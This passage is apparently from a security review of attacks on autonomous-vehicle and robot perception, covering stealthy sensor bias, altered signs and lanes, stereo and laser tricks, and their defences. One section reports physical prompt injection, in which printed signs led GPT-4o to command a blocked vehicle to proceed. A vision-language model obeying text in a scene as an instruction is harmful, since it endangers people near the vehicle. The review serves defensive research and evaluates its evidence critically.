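Identifying an attack means working out which components the attacker has altered. An attack is unidentifiable if tampering with a different set of components, no larger than the first, could have produced the same measurements. The actuator bias is unidentifiable because a sensor error that grew by 0.15 metres at every step would produce the same measured distances and residual. The sensor error would make the vehicle drift further and further from the lane, whereas under the actuator bias it settles 0.3 metres off centre. The monitor could therefore correctly raise an alarm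 but be unable to determine whether the camera or the motors had been altered.

Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that an unidentifiable attack on some number of components exists exactly when an undetectable attack exists on at most twice that number. Checking this can take a lot of computation. By their formula, a system with 20 state variables and measurements in total needs up to 38,760 tests to rule out unidentifiable attacks on three of them. In the companion paper, they designed monitors that catch every detectable attack, but showed that identifying the altered components is computationally hard.

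They also compared three kinds of monitor. A static monitor checks only whether measurements taken at the same moment are consistent with each other, so it misses every attack that acts on the system's motion, including the actuator bias. A dynamic monitor uses the history of the measurements and a model of the system, as the residual above does. An active monitor also adds a test signal to the system and looks for the response. The test signal gives no advantage against the strongest attacker, who knows the whole system and its state at all times, but it helps against weaker attacks, such as replaying old measurements.

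Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* that a detector works better if it also uses an input residual, the difference between the command and what the control law would order for the estimated state. In the lane example, the steering unit could make a similar check by comparing the command it receives with −K y. This would immediately reveal an error added on the way to the steering unit, but not an error in the motor itself. The check could therefore distinguish attacks on the output channel from attacks on the actuator, but only if the steering unit has a copy of y that the attacker cannot alter.

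### What the attacker needs

Whether an attack stays hidden also depends on the attacker's resources. In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) classify attacks along three axes: the attacker's knowledge of the system model, ability to read data, and ability to alter or block data.

| Attack | Model knowledge | Reading data | Altering or blocking data |
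|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | None | Yes | No |
| Denial of service | None | No | Yes |
| Replay of old data | None | Yes | Yes, on the channels recorded |
| Hidden constant bias | Limited | No | Yes |
| Covert attack | Complete | Yes | Yes |

An attacker needs knowledge mainly to keep a bias attack hidden. Without knowing how the system and its detector respond to a constant error in the long run, the attacker may trigger the alarm. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed needs to know less.

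"Model" here means the physical system, its controller and its detector. White-box knowledge of a driving network differs from knowledge of this model because it doesn't necessarily include the vehicle's dynamics or alarm threshold.

Teixeira and colleagues tested several attacks on four connected water tanks controlled over a wireless network. In the replay test, the attacker drained a tank while the monitor received old readings from one sensor, and the monitor raised no alarm. A slowly introduced bias made a tank overflow after about two and a half minutes, also without an alarm. Blocking about nine in ten sensor messages raised the residual, but not above the alarm threshold, and barely changed the water levels.

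These results do not carry over directly to vehicles. The tank levels were meant to stay constant, so old readings looked like current ones. Old video from a moving car would soon stop matching its steering and speed. Blocking messages had a mild effect partly because the tank levels change slowly, so the controller could manage with the last reading it received. A car on a bend has much less time before its last reading is too old to use.

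### How interference becomes a false measurement

The term s lets an attacker add any number to the measurement, but someone with a lamp or a radio transmitter has less control. Hardware security researchers have developed separate models of how a physical signal produces a false reading.

Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, treat a sensor as a chain of components, each of which turns an input and some noise into an output. The whole chain gives the measurement:

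y = f(x, n + a′)

Here x is the physical signal that enters the sensor, n is the ordinary noise at each component, and a′ is the noise that the attacker adds. This added noise is a disturbance inside the sensor, so in the lane example it contributes to s, not a. The attack works because each component accepts whatever the previous one delivers, which the paper calls a "chain of blind trust". An attack usually needs several steps, so a designer can stop it by blocking any one of them, for example with shielding, a filter or randomly timed sampling.

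*Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) covers a narrower group, out-of-band attacks. These use a signal the sensor is not meant to measure, or a path not meant to carry signals, to create a mismatch between the physical quantity and its digital value. Cryptography can protect the digital value as it travels through the vehicle, but it cannot establish that the value was correct to begin with.

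The two definitions divide attacks on cameras differently. Infrared light shone into an ordinary camera fits both. Visible light that blinds the camera fits only the definition of Yan, Shin and colleagues; the other excludes it because the camera is built to record visible light. Neither covers a false lane line on the road, since the camera records it accurately. Yan, Shin and colleagues also leave out tampering with the digital link behind the sensor. A designer who relied on either definition alone would miss several of the insertion points that lead to s.

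*A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen, 2019) grades attacks by how much control the attacker gains. An existential injection disturbs the reading beyond its normal error, a selective injection produces one signal the attacker has chosen, and a universal injection can produce any signal. The hidden bias in the lane example requires at least selective control, while blinding a camera requires only a disturbance. However, the researchers tested their framework on a smartphone microphone and on chips that digitise electrical signals. Precise control is probably much harder with a camera, because an image contains many thousands of values at once.

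Later work has not brought these models together. In *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) still describe the understanding of weaknesses in sensor hardware as fragmented.

### When a neural network does the measuring

Most results on detection and identification assume that the monitor knows the system's equations and that the system is linear, meaning that effects add up in proportion to their causes. Real vehicles meet these assumptions only approximately, but a monitor can still be useful when motion is nonlinear. Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, tested a detector for nonlinear systems on a small wheeled robot. Over 20 experiments, the average rates of false alarms and missed attacks were both below 1 per cent, and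 the average delay for each attack was at most 0.40 seconds. *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) proves that, for a certain class of nonlinear systems, a residual tends to the attack signal during an attack and to zero otherwise.

Cameras are a harder problem because nobody has an equation that gives the image for every position of the vehicle. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) therefore treats the image as the output of an unknown nonlinear function of the state, rather than describing a false image as a true one plus an error. It assumes that the neural network's error stays within a known limit only near the conditions the network was trained for. A monitor has to tolerate errors up to that limit, so an attack that causes errors of similar size can go undetected. Outside the training conditions,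 a large residual might mean an attack or just an unfamiliar road.

They define a strictly stealthy attack as one that no detector can recognise better than by guessing, and derive conditions under which an attacker can come close to this and still push the vehicle into an unsafe state. They also find that, counterintuitively, a system that returns to its target faster can be easier to attack unnoticed. In the lane example, the measured distance after a sudden sensor bias of 0.3 metres halves at every step when K = 0.5. A larger K (up to 1) shrinks it faster, so the visible trace of the attack disappears sooner.

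But this is a worst case, in which the attacker knows the system's dynamics and replaces the camera images with a consistent series showing the vehicle somewhere else. Khazraei and colleagues think this may require access to the camera's software or data link, which a person at the roadside does not have. They also point out that the designers of an attack using black lines painted on the road had not tried to hide it, and that an existing detector easily catches it.

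### Independent measurements

The usual way to overcome these limits is to add measurements that the attacker cannot tamper with. In the lane example, another sensor that measures the vehicle's position correctly would report −0.3 metres while the camera software reports zero. This difference lasts as long as the bias does, so the attacker can no longer hide the bias by introducing it slowly.

Comparing two sensors cannot show which one is wrong. Under Pasqualetti and colleagues' condition, three position sensors would be enough in this example to identify any single altered component, including the actuator. A sensor that measures only movement, such as a wheel counter, helps less because its small errors add up over time and can hide a slow bias.

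*Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives a more general condition. If the unattacked sensors are enough to track the state, a hidden attack can cause only a limited error in the estimated state. That error can still be too large for a narrow lane. The method in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) does not require knowing in advance which sensors are unattacked. It keeps a running estimate of the probability that each sensor is under attack, probes the system when the estimates are uncertain, and switches off suspected sensors.

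All of this depends on the measurements being independent of the attack, and separate hardware alone does not ensure that. A second camera would record the same false lane line as the first. Even different kinds of sensor can agree on something false, as with the pedestrian that Khan and colleagues simulated in both camera and lidar data. A monitor that checks only for disagreement between sensors would miss such an attack.

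## Outdoor and track experiments with altered scenes

An attacker can change what a camera records by altering the scene, without access to the vehicle, its software or its network. But this gives the attacker much less control over the image than malware in the perception software, which can set every pixel to an exact value. As a car approaches a sign with a printed pattern, the pattern grows in the image, changes shape with the viewing angle, and shifts in colour with the sunlight and the camera's colour correction. The pattern has to keep working through enough of these changes for the vehicle to react.

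Before physical tests, researchers usually design one pattern on a computer to work across many simulated views. Success in simulation does not reliably predict success outdoors. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes camouflage developed in a driving simulator and applied to a 1:18 scale model of a car. The camouflage deceived neural networks 66 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the type of network. This was less often than in the simulator, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real surroundings.

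An outdoor trial can show that an attack is physically possible under the conditions tested, but not how often it would work in traffic, because the researchers choose the place, the time of day, the vehicle's approach and often the software under attack. For safety, they also tend to use private ground and dummy obstacles.

### Altered road signs

In the best-known early demonstration, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put stickers on a road sign that caused a neural network to misread it, although a person could still read it easily. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a repeat of this attack on a real 35 mph speed-limit sign. The researchers photographed the sign from four distances and tested four networks on each picture. The undefended networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. After training with help from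 a larger model that links images to language, they read it correctly in 12 of 16.

These 16 cases come from four camera positions, so they are not 16 independent trials. The farthest position was 4.58 metres from the sign, which a car at the posted limit covers in about 0.3 seconds. The stickers were also designed against models other than those tested, and an attacker who designed them against the defended network might do better.

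In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), attacks using patterns along the edge of a sign succeeded in close to 80 per cent of cases when the attacker knew the model. The success rate stayed similar across viewing angles but fell with distance. The prints were on A4 paper, much smaller than real signs, so the tested distances are hard to convert into distances on a road.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers a wider range of light, from sunshine to a night scene more than 200 times darker. In a test of whether the attack transfers between models, altered speed-limit signs deceived one detector in 84 per cent of cases. Transfer between models matters because an attacker at the roadside will rarely know which model a passing car uses.

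Some researchers alter signs with infrared light, which people cannot see but many cameras record. The insertion point is still the scene, although the first error arises in the capture path. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports outdoor success rates of 80 to 100 per cent in four scenarios. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), researchers placed an infrared display in front of a real stop sign and photographed it from 5 to 20 metres away. One network was easy to deceive at every distance and another was more vulnerable at longer distances, so greater distance does not always weaken an attack. Reflections and colour correction also made the sign's red look different in the photographs than in the simulation.

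These figures are all component-level results. Researchers have run closed-loop studies and retested sign attacks on commercial cars to see whether a vehicle acts on such mistakes.

### False information on the road surface

Lane-centring systems steer continuously, so a false lane line can act on the vehicle more directly than a misread sign. In an early demonstration, the Chinese company Tencent used white stickers to make a Tesla follow a false lane, but the road had no lane lines. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, studied roads with proper markings, for which lane centring is designed. They attacked OpenPilot with a pattern that looked like a dirty repair patch.

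The test system limited how fast the steering could turn, so one deceived frame could move a car travelling at 72 kilometres an hour sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The car had to move 285 millimetres to leave its lane on a local road and 735 millimetres on a motorway. The attack therefore had to work on many frames in a row, while each steering error changed the camera's view of the patch.

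Sato and colleagues calculated these changing views from recordings of real drives. Across 80 scenarios, at least 97.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded, and they took 0.9 seconds or less on average. Drivers take about 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard, so even an attentive driver would probably have reacted too late.

The study also tested a real car, but with no patch on the road. Instead, the researchers fed a recorded trace of the attack into the car, which hit dummy obstacles in all ten runs, even with automatic emergency braking switched on. The car's other safety functions therefore did not stop the false steering in that set-up, but the runs are not evidence that a printed patch would have produced the same steering.

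A later study, *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024, revised 2026), put false markings in front of a moving car's camera, using bright stripes that sunlight forms inside a shadow on the road. Lane-detection software often tries to remove shadows first, which can make the stripes look more like paint. The insertion point is the scene, and the point of effect is image processing.

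In the field trial, a Honda Civic steered by OpenPilot first followed the real lane markings on a private test area. It then mistook one stripe and then another for the edge of its lane, and drove into cardboard barriers. The study describes one run and gives no success rate for the field. The real lane was only 1.6 metres wide, about half the width of an ordinary lane and narrower than the car, so the test is weak evidence about a normal road. The attack also depends on the sun, and therefore on the time of day, the weather and the direction of the street.

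The researchers tested several defences on images in which the attack had already succeeded:

| Defence | Share of successful attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| Adding noise or blurring the image | Close to 0% |
| Reducing the number of brightness levels | Up to about 18% |
| Very strong image compression | About 39–45% |
| Tracking the lane across several frames | 58.5–68% |

Strong compression would probably also harm normal lane keeping. Tracking works better because a real lane changes gradually from frame to frame, while a false one tends to appear suddenly. But it still let through at least about a third of the attacks.

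A detailed map could provide another check because it records the lane's position and curvature independently of the camera. The researchers expect more highly automated vehicles to be less vulnerable for this reason, but they did not test it.

The researchers tested whether people would notice the stripes in videos of a slow drive. Under clear skies, participants missed them in 80 per cent of trials and reported something unusual in 14 per cent of videos without an attack. A supervising driver may therefore do little to stop this attack, though people can more easily let their attention drift when watching a video than when driving.

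### Patterns aimed at driving models

A pattern in view can change the steering of an end-to-end driving model, even one with no separate lane detector. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attempt to lead a vehicle along a route the attacker chooses, rather than just make it crash. On a small physical vehicle, one displayed pattern produced an average steering angle of 20.5 degrees left, another produced 13.1 degrees right, and a third brought the steering back close to straight ahead. The vehicle completed the intended sequence in both test environments.

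The patterns appeared on a phone screen, which emits its own light and can switch between images. A printed pattern can do neither, so this result does not show that the same attack would work on paper.

How long a pattern stays in view also affects whether the attack succeeds. In *RACF*'s (2026) tests with a model car and stop signs, attacks succeeded in 50 per cent of cases when they lasted half a second, 90 per cent at one second and 100 per cent at three seconds. The proposed defence compares the distance measured by the camera with a lidar reading. A printed pattern on a sign would not normally change the lidar reading, so a disagreement between the two can reveal the attack.

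### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

A stereo camera measures distance with two lenses side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the left and right images than a distant one, and software converts this shift into a distance:

Z = f × b / d

Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, b the gap between the lenses in metres and d the shift in pixels. To find d, the software uses stereo matching, which takes a small area of the left image and looks for the most similar area in the right image.

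A repeating pattern makes the search ambiguous because each stripe looks like the next. Suppose f × b is 80 and the true shift is 8 pixels, so the object is 10 metres away. If the software pairs a stripe with a neighbour 4 pixels to one side, it finds a shift of 4 pixels and a distance of 20 metres, which is 10 metres too far. If it picks the neighbour on the other side, it finds a shift of 12 pixels and a distance of 6.7 metres, which is 3.3 metres too close.

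In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns to shift the measured distance of real obstacles. With the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They also tested a second commercial camera, two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo images with lidar. The different approaches shared this weakness, so it is not specific to one manufacturer.

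Each lens captures a normal picture of a striped object, and the distance estimate goes wrong only when the software compares the two pictures. The attack therefore enters through the scene but takes effect in stereo matching. This division is not perfectly sharp, because the researchers trace the weakness to how cameras sample an image into pixels and to their calibration. These probably introduce small differences that determine which of several similar stripes the software selects as the match.

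Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made a widely used autonomous-driving framework judge part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, according to *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, a University of Florida press release about the study. In a driving test, an attack lasting half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking. The team tested the attack with a real vehicle at a controlled facility and used a simulator to examine speeds of up to 40 kilometres an hour. The results don't show how the attack would work at motorway speeds.

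Unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision. Overestimating the distance to an obstacle could be worse, because the vehicle might brake too late. A fence with regular slats can also cause false matches, so both errors can occur without an attacker.

Existing defences did not work in the study. Bhupathiraju and colleagues instead propose using the similarity scores that stereo matching produces. Normally, one candidate match is clearly better than the others. If several are almost equally good, the software can recognise that the pattern repeats and avoid choosing a wrong distance. The team made a corresponding change to the neural networks. Because this defence acts where the attack takes effect, it should also help with ordinary fences. But the vehicle may need another sensor to supply the distances that the software suppresses.

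Earlier work had exploited the same tendency to pair similar-looking things. *DoubleStar* (2021) used projected light to create a false obstacle, because the software treated two separate light sources as one nearby object. *Cheating Stereo Matching* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) covered a vehicle's whole surface with a pattern instead of using a flat patch, so that the deception would hold from different viewpoints.

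In *DepthVanish*, however, Xing, Cao and colleagues found that repeated textures that misled stereo software in digital tests performed poorly as physical patches. Those textures were specially optimised, so the finding does not contradict the 2026 study, but it is a reason not to generalise from one pattern to another.

### Drones that follow a person

Some drones can use a camera to follow a person at a steady distance. The tracking software draws a box around the person, and the drone moves forward when the box shrinks and back when it grows. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used a patterned umbrella to make the software track only a small part of the pattern. The box shrinks, so the drone comes closer, as it would if the person were moving away.

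The geometry is simple. An object of height s at distance d appears in the image with height f × s / d. If the box suddenly covers something only a fraction r as tall as the person, the drone restores the original size of the box by moving to a distance of:

d = r × d₀

Here d₀ is the starting distance. A drone that starts 12 metres away and tracks something half as tall as the person would end up 6 metres away.

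The researchers first tested tracking models whose inner workings they knew. For safety, a person carried the drone towards the umbrella until the tracking box had regained its original size, so these tests covered tracking, not autonomous flight. With some patterns, the tracked area kept shrinking as the drone approached, and the drone ended within half a metre of the umbrella every time, which never happened with the other patterns. The drone finished within 9 metres in every test, but it had started between 6 and 12 metres away, so some starting positions already met that criterion.

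Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing how their software worked:

| Drone | Starting distance | Result in ten flights |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Within 9 m in six, within 6 m in three, no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Six crashes |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Eight crashes |

Only one of the umbrella patterns worked on these drones. Six successes in ten flights are also statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent, even if all conditions stay the same. But the tests show that the weakness exists in products on sale, not only in research software.

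An obvious defence is to check whether the tracked object behaves consistently over time. The researchers tried two such checks on recorded video. PercepGuard checks whether the bounding box changes the way a pedestrian's would, and VOGUES compares the tracking result with the output of a separate detector and with the person's posture. The table shows how often each raised an alarm.

| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
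|---|---|---|
| Normal tracking | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| Attack that ignores the check | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Attack designed to pass the check | 2.8% | 52.4% |

Both checks worked much less well against an attacker who had prepared for them. VOGUES raised more alarms for an ordinary umbrella than for the prepared attack, so lowering its threshold would not help. The researchers assumed that this attacker knew the tracking model and the defence, and they did not use the prepared attack against the commercial drones. A sensor that measures the distance to the person directly would be a more independent check, because the size of the box does not affect it.

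### Written text as an instruction

A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text. In some experimental vehicles, its output serves as a driving command, such as to stop or continue. The model converts the operator's instructions and the camera image into a common internal form and processes them together, so words on a sign can influence it much like words from the operator. The camera records the sign accurately, and the model may read it correctly. The error occurs when the model treats the sign's words as an instruction.

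In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this with a small robotic vehicle and printed signs. Another vehicle blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. The table shows how often each model output a command to proceed.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the blocking vehicle | Sign to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

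In one case, GPT-4o identified a possible collision if the vehicle moved forward, but still gave the command to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. Better perception would not have prevented this error, since the model had already detected both the obstacle and the danger.

These percentages are based on the models' answers to photographs taken from different positions and in different light. Both models date from 2024, so the figures do not show how current ones would respond. For the tests without an attack, the researchers removed the sign altogether instead of using one with harmless text. Some of the effect could therefore in principle come from the presence of a sign, although the model's explanation suggests that the words mattered.

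*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) includes a control condition alongside its 20 attack texts. Its 5,670 trials give three models the same overhead pictures of a robot's workspace, which allows a fair comparison. However, the trials end with a written plan, so they do not show what a robot would physically do.

Attacks that use text also depend on how the text appears to the camera. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in simulations, larger text generally worked better and rotating the text weakened the attack, even when a person could still read it easily. The paper also reports physical navigation tests in an office, on one floor of a building and outdoors at road level.

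The simplest defence would be to make the model ignore all text in the scene, but robots often need to read. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) describes a walking robot that uses warning signs to choose its path. It could still interpret the signs after the researchers digitally removed the specific instructions and left only words such as "danger". Burbano and colleagues also point out that autonomous cars need to understand people who direct traffic with signs. Accepting instructions only from authorised people might work in a private home, but would hardly work on a public street. Burbano and colleagues argue that a model should instead judge whether an instruction fits the surroundings and the model's task.

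*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) reports an attempt to build such a defence for a robot arm. Without it, GPT-4o moved a toy despite a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet. It also refused a harmless task because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". With the defence, the system followed the warning and ignored the artwork. Two cases are too few to show how reliably the defence distinguishes relevant text from irrelevant text.

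## Laboratory experiments on the lens, the sensor and the image link

Some attacks make the camera itself produce a false picture, unlike a false lane line or a striped obstacle, which a working camera films accurately. Researchers study most of these attacks on a laboratory bench, where they can fix the camera in place, change one condition at a time, and compare the picture with one taken without interference. A bench test is a good way to find out whether a mechanism exists and over what distance it works, but it can't show whether anyone could aim at a small lens behind the windscreen of an approaching car and keep the interference going long enough to matter.

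### Blinding and infrared light

Each element of an image sensor can register only a limited amount of light during one exposure. Light beyond that limit does not change the element's reading, so detail in that part of the picture disappears. A strong lamp or laser pointed at the lens can do this to most of the frame. *Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains why the sensor's colour filter offers little protection. A red filter blocks most but not all green light, so a strong enough green laser overloads the red, green and blue elements and turns the picture white.

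An attacker who blinds a camera can't choose what it records instead, and software can easily recognise a white picture. Weaker beams are harder to detect. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) describes a detector that combines image statistics with geometric features, since simple filters catch only the obvious artefacts. The detector reached an accuracy of over 90 per cent on a compact computer, but that may not be enough for a camera that takes 30 frames a second. If even 1 per cent of normal frames set off an alarm, the system would raise 18 false alarms a minute, unless it waited for several suspicious frames in a row.

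Kühr and colleagues list two attacks that exploit an image sensor's response to infrared light, one tested from less than 10 centimetres away and the other from up to 10 metres. A filter that blocks infrared should prevent both, but they also cite research that uses light outside the visible range to detect pedestrians better. Designers may therefore have to choose between seeing more at night and protecting the sensor from these attacks.

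### Flare and altered lenses

Some of the light that enters a lens bounces between its glass surfaces and reaches the sensor in the wrong place. This effect, called lens flare, can leave a faint second image (a "ghost") of a bright source. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) describes how an attacker can use flare and automatic exposure to project patterns into a camera from a distance, creating false objects or altering real ones. Automatic exposure probably helps because a bright projection makes the camera reduce its sensitivity, which darkens the real scene around the ghost.

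An attacker can also put an additional lens in front of the camera's own. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation*, studied how this affects software that estimates distance from a single camera. Such software relies partly on how large things look. If the added lens makes a car 30 metres away look one and a half times as tall, the car looks as tall as it normally would at 20 metres.

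In 2026, researchers from Munich presented "perspective-shift attacks" at VehicleSec. According to Laskov's *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (2026), the attacker sticks a material over a camera or a lidar, so the attack requires physical contact with the car. Judging by the name, the sensor then sees the scene from a shifted angle. A constant shift would resemble the hidden sensor bias in the lane-keeping example from control theory, which a monitor can detect only when it begins. Here the shift could begin while the car was parked and switched off.

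Anything attached to the lens travels with the car, so the attacker does not need to aim at a moving target. However, someone has to reach the car to attach it, and the owner may notice.

### How a laser can change the colour of a traffic light

With a rolling shutter, a brief flash marks only the lines exposed at that moment. Yan and colleagues used this to place a coloured laser stripe over the image of a traffic light, so that software would classify red as green or green as red.

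The exposure time limits how narrow the stripe can be. Suppose a sensor starts a new line every 0.03 milliseconds. With an exposure of 0.3 milliseconds, about 10 lines are being exposed at any moment, and a very short flash marks only those 10. With an exposure of 15 milliseconds, the same flash marks about 500. *Invisible Perturbations* (2021) lists long exposures among the limits of rolling-shutter attacks for this reason. Cameras generally need longer exposures at night, so darkness doesn't necessarily make this attack easier.

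A typical system first detects where the traffic light is and then classifies its colour, so the stripe also has to change the classification without disrupting detection. In the tests, a stripe across the whole traffic light barely affected detection, while one that covered only part of it often made the detector less confident, perhaps because it broke up the outline. The right brightness varied with the traffic light, the angle and the background, and the researchers found no single range that reliably made the system classify red as green.

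They therefore simulated the laser's effect on pictures of each traffic light and searched for settings that worked. This means their success rates apply to an attacker who has studied the same type of camera and photographed the traffic light in advance.

| Test | Red read as green | Green read as red |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated stripes on 498 traffic lights in photographs | 18.2% | 34.4% |
| Real laser, five stationary cameras | 20.5% | 53.9% |
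| The most vulnerable of these cameras | 30% | 86.25% |
| Laser aimed by hand at a moving car | 42.1% | 18% |

The stationary tests used a real traffic light on a rooftop, with lamps half the usual size. The researchers placed it in 120 combinations of distance, position and direction for each colour, and passed the pictures to two open-source recognition systems. The paper's text gives an overall rate of 44.95 per cent for green read as red, but the results it lists for each camera and system average 53.9 per cent. Averaged the same way, the results show that the software failed to detect the traffic light in 40 per cent of the attacks on red lights and 35 per cent of those on green ones. This failure is less dangerous than a wrong colour, because a car can slow down if it finds no traffic light where its map shows one.

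The most vulnerable camera used a sensor thought to be the one in Tesla cars. The attack worked less well on two dashcams, possibly because their wide lenses make a traffic light look small. The laser worked mostly within 45 degrees of the direction the camera pointed. It still worked from about 35 metres, the longest distance the rooftop allowed.

### From the rooftop to a moving car

Yan and colleagues then tested whether the deception would last while the view changed, which a stationary test cannot show. They put the laser inside a car, next to the camera, and drove at 5 to 20 kilometres an hour. The attack succeeded in 23 of 27 trials (85 per cent), and in the best cases the wrong colour persisted for more than a second.

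Next, one researcher stood at the roadside, 40 to 80 metres away, and aimed the laser by hand. The beam stayed on the camera in 77 of 88 trials, but the software read the wrong colour in only 25 (28 per cent of all trials). The researchers attribute the lower success rate to unsteady aim, which makes the light reaching the camera fluctuate. They expect better equipment to help but didn't test any.

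The roadside tests also reversed the bench result on which error was more common. From the roadside, the attack in *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) turned red into green more than twice as often as green into red (16 of 38 trials against 9 of 50). The paper's summary that the attack is stronger when it turns green into red fits only the results from the stationary cameras. The reversal matters for judging the risk because running a red light is the more dangerous mistake. The paper does not explain it, and the numbers are small.

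All of these tests took place on closed ground at 20 kilometres an hour or less. A car takes about 7 seconds to cover 40 metres at 20 kilometres an hour but less than 3 at 50, so at the higher speed the attacker has less time to find the lens and hold the beam on it. The attacker also gets no feedback from the camera and so can't know exactly where in the picture the stripe will fall. Yan and colleagues treat its position as probabilistic.

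### Reading the lines in random order

The attack relies on neighbouring lines being exposed at nearly the same time. Yan and colleagues propose changing this by having the sensor either expose its lines in random order or keep the usual order but start each frame from a random line.

Reading the lines in random order breaks up the stripe. For example, the laser might mark 60 lines of a 1,000-line picture in which the traffic light is 40 lines tall. In the usual order, the 60 lines form one band that can cover the whole traffic light. Random order scatters them over the picture, so on average only two or three cross the traffic light. A random starting line would leave the band intact, but the band would jump from frame to frame and cover the traffic light only now and then.

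The researchers simulated exposing the lines in random order and showed that this scatters the stripe, but they didn't build such a sensor. It would require a new chip, so it wouldn't protect cars already on the road. It would probably also reduce image quality. A rolling shutter makes a fast-moving object look slanted, and random order would turn that slant into a ragged edge, which might be worse for recognition software. Exposing all lines at once (a global shutter) would also prevent stripes, but most cameras with CMOS sensors, the common type, don't work this way because of limits on how fast the chip can read out data. None of these changes would stop a laser from blinding the camera.

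### Patterns, sound and radio signals

An attacker can exploit the sensor's regular grid without adding any light. When a camera films fine, regular lines, they can interact with the grid to produce broad bands that exist only in the picture. This effect is called moiré and is familiar from striped shirts on television. One study that Kühr and colleagues reviewed used it to make software misclassify objects.

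Sound can disturb cameras with moving parts. Some lenses focus by shifting position, and vibrations at the right pitch can push them out of place. Other cameras use a motion sensor to detect shaking and compensate for it. Ji and colleagues (2021) used sound to disturb that sensor. The camera then corrected for movement that had not happened, which blurred the picture and caused object detectors to make mistakes. A camera with a fixed lens and no stabilisation should be immune to both kinds of attack. The two lens attacks in Kühr and colleagues' review worked only from less than 10 centimetres away.

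Circuits inside a camera can pick up electromagnetic signals, as an aerial does, and mix them with the picture. One such attack in the same review had a range of less than a metre. Jiang and colleagues (2023) showed that such interference can cause coloured strips, and that a compact device near a car's camera could trigger it while the car is in operation. As with material on the lens, the attacker has to get close to the camera but does not have to aim at it.

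### When high dynamic range imaging helps

An HDR camera should be harder to blind because it usually merges several exposures taken in quick succession, and a beam that overloads the long exposure may leave the short one usable.

Kühr and colleagues tested this idea with a stop sign 10 metres from a small camera and a laser just below the sign, pointing at the lens. The table shows an object detector's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

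| Detected object | No laser | Laser, HDR off | Laser, HDR on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign above the laser | 0.9996 | Not detected | 0.9895 |
| Building mistaken for a train | Not detected | 0.9923 | 0.9672 |

HDR recovered the stop sign almost completely. It was much less effective against the other error, in which the software mistook a building for a train only when the laser was on. The test covered one scene with one camera, so it shows that HDR can help but not how often.

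In this test the laser produced continuous glare. The pulsed light that Domeke and colleagues studied breaks the merging software's assumption that every exposure shows the same scene under the same light. Manufacturers don't disclose how their cameras merge exposures, so outsiders can't say exactly why extra light darkens the result. One plausible reason is that the software gives less weight to an overloaded long exposure, which was the only one with any detail of a dark scene.

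The researchers tested seven cameras in a dim room from 2 metres away. They compared the pulsed light with steady light of the same measured brightness, and with light that flashed at random rates. The table shows how many frames were at least 80 per cent darker under the pulsed light than under each of the other two.

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashing |
|---|---|---|
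| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ, no HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Three other cameras | 0% | 0% |

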